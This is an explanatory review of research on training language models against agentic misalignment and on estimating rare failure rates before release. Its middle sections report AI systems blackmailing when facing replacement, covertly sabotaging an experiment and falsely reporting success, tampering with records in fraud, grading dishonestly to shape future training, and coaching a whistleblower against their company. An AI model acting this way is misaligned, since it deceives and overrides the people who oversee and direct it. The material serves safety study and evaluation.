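The first attempt used about 10,000 transcripts, all showing an AI resisting a temptation very similar to the ones in the test, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. The sample responses suggest why. In one, an AI that inspects boats had a chance to sabotage a competitor and didn't, but it paid more attention to a damaged propeller than to why sabotage would be wrong. A model could learn from this to get on with the urgent task, which wouldn't help it resist temptation when no other task is urgent.

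To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being told to. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples. They also tried selecting responses with Claude's reward model, but this worked even worse than the first attempt. They believe that the reward model, like Claude, had not learned well what good behavior looks like in such situations. The assistant's training and the reward model's training can therefore lack good examples of the same situations.

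In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, such as having to arbitrate a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and Claude only gives advice. These chats resemble the honeypots much less than the test-like data does, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of that data. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

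Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the honeypots. Because Sonnet 4.5's training data resembled the test, the test had become a poor measure of how the model behaved in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons behind an action matter more than the action itself. Their results fit this, but an experiment on the advice data also supports a simpler explanation, that training on better responses reduces misbehavior. In the last step of producing that data, Claude rewrote each response to agree more closely with its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could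 have improved the advice as well as the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which improvement reduced misbehavior.

#### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also tried to change Claude's expectations directly. It trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are left out of the table above because they cover only blackmail and come from different models. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

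In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents survived reinforcement learning. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Apparently the models had learned part of what the documents taught as knowledge about a character and didn't fully apply it to themselves.

The simplest change was to add tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to existing safety training. The user's messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. The model still improved noticeably faster on the honeypots, though the gain was small. If safety examples never mention tools, a model can learn to be careful only when no tools are present. Adding unused tools means that careful behavior no longer appears only in examples without them. Because the tools and system prompts changed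 together, the prompts may account for some of the gain.

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of these methods add up. An example with invented numbers shows why they might. Suppose in some share of dilemmas, the model acts as the character it learned in safety training and misbehaves 1% of the time. In the rest, it reverts to its pretraining prior and misbehaves far more often.

| Change | Acts as the trained character | Misbehavior after reverting | Overall misbehavior |
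| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 70% | 22% |
| Stories about good AIs | 70% | 20% | 7% |
| More varied safety data | 95% | 70% | 4% |
| Both | 95% | 20% | 2% |

A developer who can't foresee every situation has reason to use both varied safety data, which makes the model revert less often, and better stories, which make reverting less harmful.

### When the same examples teach different lessons

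The clearest evidence that models can generalize from different features of the same examples comes from an experiment on cheese preferences. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The chats didn't indicate whether the reason for preferring cream cheese was its low price, its popularity in America, or simply taste.

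Before this fine-tuning, each copy had trained on synthetic documents that explained the preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a belief in affordable goods, and the second's to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions on economic and cultural questions. Since both copies were fine-tuned on the same cheese chats, only the documents can explain the difference.

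Li and colleagues call the method *model spec midtraining* because it takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. They also tested it on honeypots in which a company's email agent learns it may be replaced. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaves | Qwen3-32B misbehaves |
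| --- | --- | --- |
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. This makes sense if the examples teach the model to act and the documents determine how it interprets the examples.

More examples can partly replace the explanation. Li and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Models given the documents needed 10 to 60 times less data to do as well as models without them. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and misbehavior was close to zero either way. The method may therefore matter less to a company that can afford a lot of fine-tuning, although a harder test might still show a difference.

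The training was also closer to the test than it first appears. The model was never trained to act as an email agent facing replacement, but it was trained on a lot of text about how to think about being replaced. The documents discussed fear of termination and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The experiment is good evidence that lessons can carry over from conversation to action, but weaker evidence about dilemmas whose subject the training documents don't cover.

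### How far the lessons carry

OpenAI had less success with a related method, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a second copy on as many documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

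On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In chat tests, the copies that had read about good AIs and bad AIs did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On one chat test of concern for people's well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. In agentic tests, the three were indistinguishable on average.

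These results suggest that stories about good AIs are not enough to make a model good. They conflict with Anthropic's results less than they seem to. The copy trained on documents about good AIs clearly did better than the other copy on only a few tests, but one of them was blackmail, where Anthropic also measured some of its largest gains. OpenAI's documents described AIs in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's also explained the principles in its constitution. OpenAI's model also had no safety training, so it had no examples of good behavior for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues found that such examples were half of what made their method work.

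Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is also cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt, with 10,000 test-like transcripts, also generalized poorly. But it suggests that their better methods haven't solved the problem in general.

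#### New failures in the summer of 2026

Newer Claude models rarely or never resort to blackmail in the original test, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other situations in which leading models fail. They invented scenarios, had an AI auditor play them out, and ran most of them 20 times per model. They describe four kinds of failure:

- *Covert sabotage.* An AI research agent objected to an experiment that would have altered another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.
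- *Help with fraud.* A founder who was closing his company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.
- *False labels.* Claude models that were grading transcripts knowingly gave wrong labels to protect behavior they approved of.
- *Coaching a whistleblower.* Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was misreporting a safety result. When it couldn't contact outsiders itself, it gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her word a post for a channel shared with researchers at other AI labs.

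The false labels matter especially because AI graders produce training data for other models. In this experiment, the grader read transcripts in which another Claude model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The grader had to say whether that model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, but the researchers told the grader that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse such requests.

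Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. With the same transcripts and question, the rate fell to 17% when the researchers said instead that a "yes" would count against the behavior. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74% to 3%. Some Claude models still gave wrong answers when they had an explicit option to decline.

The graders graded dishonestly out of concern about surveillance and suffering, which doesn't look like a reversion to stories about evil machines. Training a model to care about ethics may therefore carry over to new situations without the limits that should come with it. The experiment can't show that Claude's ethical training caused the problem, because Lynch and colleagues didn't compare the same model with and without that training. They also chose transcripts likely to engage Claude's values, so the much lower rates of dishonest grading in other companies'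 models don't prove that those models are more honest graders.

The study is evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are in real use. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, some of which sometimes identified the scenario as a possible test. A low failure rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make the model fail. Still, if every new search finds new failures, a developer can't assume that fixing the known ones has solved the problem.

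### Principles where the rules run out

Training can't include most combinations of circumstances, so developers increasingly want models to apply principles to cases that no rule covers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover all the rare situations that come up in real use, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Anthropic's constitution puts even more weight on judgment and character. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the difference between the two companies has, if anything, grown, because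 OpenAI's document still consists mainly of rules for action.

Principles have an advantage over specific rules when a case comes up that the rules don't cover. Suppose the operator of a recipe app allows only talk about cooking, with an exception for allergic reactions. A user might then mention that her carbon monoxide alarm has been going off since she lit the stove. A model that has learned the reason for the exception can handle this case without another rule.

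Whether that advantage matters depends on how often cases fall outside the rules. Suppose a model trained on rules fails in 1% of the cases they cover and 40% of the others, while a model that relies on judgment fails in 3% of all cases. The first model fails less often overall if the rules leave out 2% of cases (1.8%), but more often if they leave out 10% (4.9%). The two fail equally often when the rules leave out about 5%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the better choice also depends on how harmful each failure is.

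The main objection to relying on a model's judgment is that people can't easily predict or check it. A program can verify that a model never sent investors a notice without a lawyer's approval, but whether the model acted in their best interests is a matter of opinion. OpenAI similarly argues for explicit rules because a model told only to be helpful and safe decides what that means, and people have no specific text to debate or revise. An AI grader could check the model's judgment, but it may share the model's principles and excuse the same mistakes. Lynch and colleagues warn of this problem and describe a case in which one AI sabotages an experiment and another declines to report it because it has the same objection.

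The researchers' own results show that a precise rule can help. When they specified that any refusal, even an ethical one, counted as not following instructions, Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell from 86% to 7%. But about three quarters of its responses now contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. A missing label is much better than a false one, since the people in charge at least know that they don't have an answer. The refusals also show that the rule hadn't changed what the model protected.

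Models given rules can also behave unpredictably. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models were neither to assist with illegal activity nor to act as law enforcers, so GPT-5.5 should have refused to continue in the fraud scenario. In some runs it helped the founder, in another it refused to send the misleading notice, and in another it wrote to the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

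Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misbehavior, and both made the models less likely to misuse a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results suggest that explaining rules works better than adding more detailed ones, at least for these two models and this kind of dilemma. They don't support doing without rules, since all three specs had them.

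The companies' documents combine rules and judgment. OpenAI keeps a small set of hard rules that neither users nor operators can override, and leaves more to judgment elsewhere. Anthropic limits what Claude may do on its own judgment. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to prefer the safest option, such as objecting or refusing to continue, if it thinks it should depart from what operators or users want. This makes judgment easier to check, because an observer who can't tell whether Claude's reasoning was sound can still see whether it declined openly or edited a file in secret. The graders that gave false labels could have declined too, so the instruction doesn't yet reliably govern behavior.

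Written principles also need examples, which can leave the same ambiguity as the chats about cheese. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples each have an answer that several considerations support. A reader or a model can give the same answer in every case without having learned which consideration should take priority when they conflict.

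## Estimating before release how often a model will fail in use

Better training can make failures rarer, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will still fail. Tests can miss a failure because they contain too few inputs. If one request in a million causes the failure, 1,000 test prompts will almost certainly miss it. Running more tests of the same kind can solve this problem, but it doesn't help when the tests contain the wrong kind of input. A million coding questions, for example, reveal little about how a model will manage someone's email.

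### How rare failures add up

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests that the developer picked at random from real use. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out only failure rates above 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of about 2.5 billion messages a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 7.5 million failures a day.

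When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10 million messages would therefore take 30 million trials without a failure. Even at one failure in 10 million messages, ChatGPT would produce 250 failures a day. That many would be serious if they helped people plan attacks, though not if they were just badly written recipes.

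In most tests, a model also answers each question only once, although its word choice is partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

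An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. There were so many answers to each request that if the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged answers to fewer than a fifth of the requests given to Olmo, so judging errors probably explain little of Llama's result.

### Forecasting from near misses

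A test that records only passes and failures doesn't measure how likely the model was to fail on each input. The *elicitation probability* of an input is the chance that a single response to it shows a given behavior. If a tester tries two requests once each, the model may refuse both, even if one would elicit a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

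1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test input.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. Statisticians call this share the survival probability.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more inputs.

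The score rises with the probability, from −2.6 for one in a million to −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. The score has no upper limit, so extending the line never produces a forecast probability above 100%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. For many distributions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the survival probability falls in a straight line as the score rises:

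log(survival probability) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n, whose logarithm is −log n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has the plus sign. The score Q(n) converts back to a probability as e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

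As an invented example, suppose the method uses 1,000 test inputs. The ten highest scores then run roughly from the input that ranks one in 100 to the one that ranks one in 1,000. If the first has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the second has one of 0.1%, the line through them has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4.

| Number of inputs (n) | Score that one input in n exceeds | Elicitation probability | Source |
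| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | Forecast |

No test input made the model fail even once in 500 tries, but the developer can expect the worst of a million inputs to make it fail about once in 20 tries. With the sign as printed in the formula, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 99% instead of 2.1%. The method would have performed very poorly with that formula, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

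A developer can also use the same line to estimate how many inputs will exceed some threshold, such as a 50% chance of failure, or to estimate the chance of at least one failure among all responses. That chance can be high even if each input is very unlikely to elicit a failure. For example, if each of 100,000 inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

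#### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They then made forecasts from small sets of requests and checked them against much larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

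The alternative they tested fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for the line. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

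An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average error was still less than 2 percentage points because the probabilities were so small. The method is therefore better for estimating roughly how fast the risk grows than for giving a reliable number in any one case.

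In a second experiment, without attackers, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked a model multiple-choice questions, for example about whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, their forecasts were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

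#### Estimating the probabilities cheaply

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating responses. But a model can express the same information in many other ways. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then applying importance weights to correct for the alteration. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000.

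Their method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by drawing more samples from half-written responses that seem likely to end in a failure, but their method also requires access to the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates for individual inputs could improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

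The probability of a harmful answer also depends on the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model, and this probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. One wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model treats a request. The researchers also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests in the second group also appeared in the first with different wording. The test therefore shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it can handle new kinds of request.

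### When the rare inputs are of a different kind

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Their larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of their test sets, and both came from the same generator. The researchers leave distribution shift to later work and note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

Even a random sample from the right distribution can be too small to represent it. In the invented example above, suppose one input in 20,000 belongs to a rare kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of containing none of these. The line is then based only on the other inputs, and it forecasts a worst failure probability of 2.1% among 100,000 inputs. The true worst probability is 50%, because those 100,000 inputs will contain about five of the rare kind. The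 rare kind is part of the unseen mass, and the scores of common inputs may carry no information about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real prompts. They took WildChat messages labeled toxic and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its response with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

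They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. To keep the model from becoming predictably bad, they allow only changes that lower an input's risk. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. It also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts. The developer still needs a training set large enough to contain the rare kinds of input.

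### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most direct way to avoid testing on the wrong inputs is to use the ones that people actually send. OpenAI does this with a method called *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
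2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions count how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data, and it excluded business accounts, other companies' products and anything with an attached file.

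#### Which way the rates would move

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate of that content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

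This advantage is clear but smaller than it seems, because three of the difficult prompts' six mistakes concerned extremist content, on which those tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which cover 4 of the 13 large changes, were made without knowledge of the outcome. The simulation was right in all four of those cases and the difficult prompts in two.

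#### How high the rates would be

The simulation also forecasts how often the model will fail in use, which difficult prompts can't do directly because they cause failures more often than ordinary use does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

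A forecast needs to be compared with what the developer could have guessed without it, most simply that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change this much.

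The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it knows to be made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
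| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first forecast, the simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in false statements about tools, which a developer who assumed that nothing would change would have missed. The last forecast, for *calculator hacking*, was the worst. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became more common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

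In six of the 20 categories, the forecast was either at least double the previous rate or at most about half of it. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in four of those six. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough to establish that a problem has appeared or gone away.

The study's history also calls for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures for the competing methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The researchers disclose all of this and say that the simulation's remaining advantage over difficult prompts in forecasting rates should not count as a confirmed prediction.

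A forecast can match the rate measured in use even when both are inaccurate. If the same grader is used for both and wrongly flags 5 harmless responses in every 100,000, it adds about 5 per 100,000 to each rate. For a rare behavior, the two rates could agree closely even if most of the flagged cases were false alarms.

#### Finding new kinds of misbehavior

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI discovered it only after the release. Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on a simulation of that release and found that it would have revealed the problem in advance. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehavior they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common. The search found nothing new in the real GPT-5.4 conversations.

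This is reassuring only about behaviors common enough for the search to detect. The researchers assumed that it would detect any behavior that occurred at least ten times. In about 700,000 conversations, a behavior that occurs once in 35,000 responses would appear about 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten. The search could easily miss a rarer behavior.

### Where the errors came from

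A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation fails to reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an additional replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations after the release. The total error is then a product:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in the additional replay) × (rate in the additional replay / forecast)

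The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. The second compares two simulations that differ only in whether the conversations came from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2. If the forecast were 10 cases per 100,000, the additional replay 15 and the real rate 60, the environment would account for a factor of 4 (60/15) and the change in conversations for a factor of 1.5 (15/10). The two errors can also point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

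For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference. This is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

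The factor of 2.5 also includes the effect of replaying conversations that contain GPT-5.2's replies instead of GPT-5.4's. This mismatch apparently did limited harm to the estimates in ordinary chats. The researchers simulated only one response per conversation, and simulating several gave no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

#### Why a new capability is different

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, released within a few months of each other. Most users probably asked both for similar things. Their conversations therefore differed mainly by an input shift, and the old conversations still contained examples of nearly everything people asked the newer model for.

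A new capability, such as managing a user's email, creates a coverage gap that replaying more old conversations can't fill. Suppose the old uses lead to 20 failures per 100,000 responses, and the new feature accounts for 5% of responses and leads to 1,000 failures per 100,000. The overall rate will be 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69 per 100,000, but a perfect simulation of the old uses would forecast 20. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such sudden changes.

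Use also changes between releases. A single model's misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts at the time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Tests that models recognize

Test inputs can also be unrealistic because they look like a test, and a model that recognizes this may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99 to 100% of the records from standard tests as evaluations.

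The tests were often recognizable from their format, for example when a task looked like an exam question or required a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing their homework.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how people might oversee or grade its work.

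| Source of the conversation | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Recognizing an exam question as a test is harmless if the model still tries to solve it. The high figures in the tests for scheming and cheating matter more, because the model has a reason to behave differently in those tests. The researchers used AI monitors to judge how much thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions. The influence was also much greater in the scheming and cheating tests than in simulated conversations.

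The low rates for simulation are averages over mostly ordinary requests. Requests that could lead to serious harm are a small part of traffic, so a model might be suspicious of many of them without noticeably changing the average. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 on its own earlier conversations. A new model might notice that the replies attributed to it don't sound like its own, or that a tool doesn't work as it should.

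### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but in agentic use the model may edit files or send requests to other computers. Those files may have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to a programming agent based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. To make the invented tool results realistic, they gave the simulator four resources:

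- the record of the original task, so that repeated commands could return the same results
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the additional resources, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

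This shows that the simulation fooled one particular judge. The judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed the simulator's mistakes, and a more capable model might still detect the simulation. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks was a more direct test, and it gave misbehavior rates close to the real ones. In most categories, the simulation predicted more misbehavior from GPT-5.5 than GPT-5.4 had shown, but Williams and colleagues report no comparison with what GPT-5.5 later did in use. The record of the original task also becomes less useful when the new model takes a different approach, which is when a developer most needs to know what it will do.

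### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of real misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

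That accuracy is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were up to three years old and came from an unrepresentative group of people. It suggests that many of these behaviors depend more on the model than on the exact mix of requests. But the forecasts were much less useful for choosing between models. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When two models differ by less than a factor of two, a 2.44-fold error can easily hide the difference.

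Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviors was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat consists of chats with ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models. It also has nothing comparable to long tasks in which a model uses tools.

### A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations

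If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of including a failure, and a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Whether a forecast from elicitation probabilities can do better depends on how failures are distributed across inputs. If many ordinary inputs each carry a tiny risk, repeated sampling can reveal it even if normal testing produced no failures. If one input in 10 million makes the model fail every time, the forecast works only if the model's probability of failing rises gradually as inputs become more extreme. Forecasting such a failure from 10,000 test inputs means extrapolating to 1,000 times as many inputs, the largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested.

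| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment simulation | Failures common enough to occur in the sample | Almost anything as rare as one in 10 million |
| Forecast from elicitation probabilities | Risks that grow steadily towards the rare inputs | A separate kind of input that the test lacks |
| Deliberate search for failures | Failures that someone thought to look for | How often they will occur in use |
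| Monitoring after release | Failures that have already happened | Failures that the monitor doesn't recognize |

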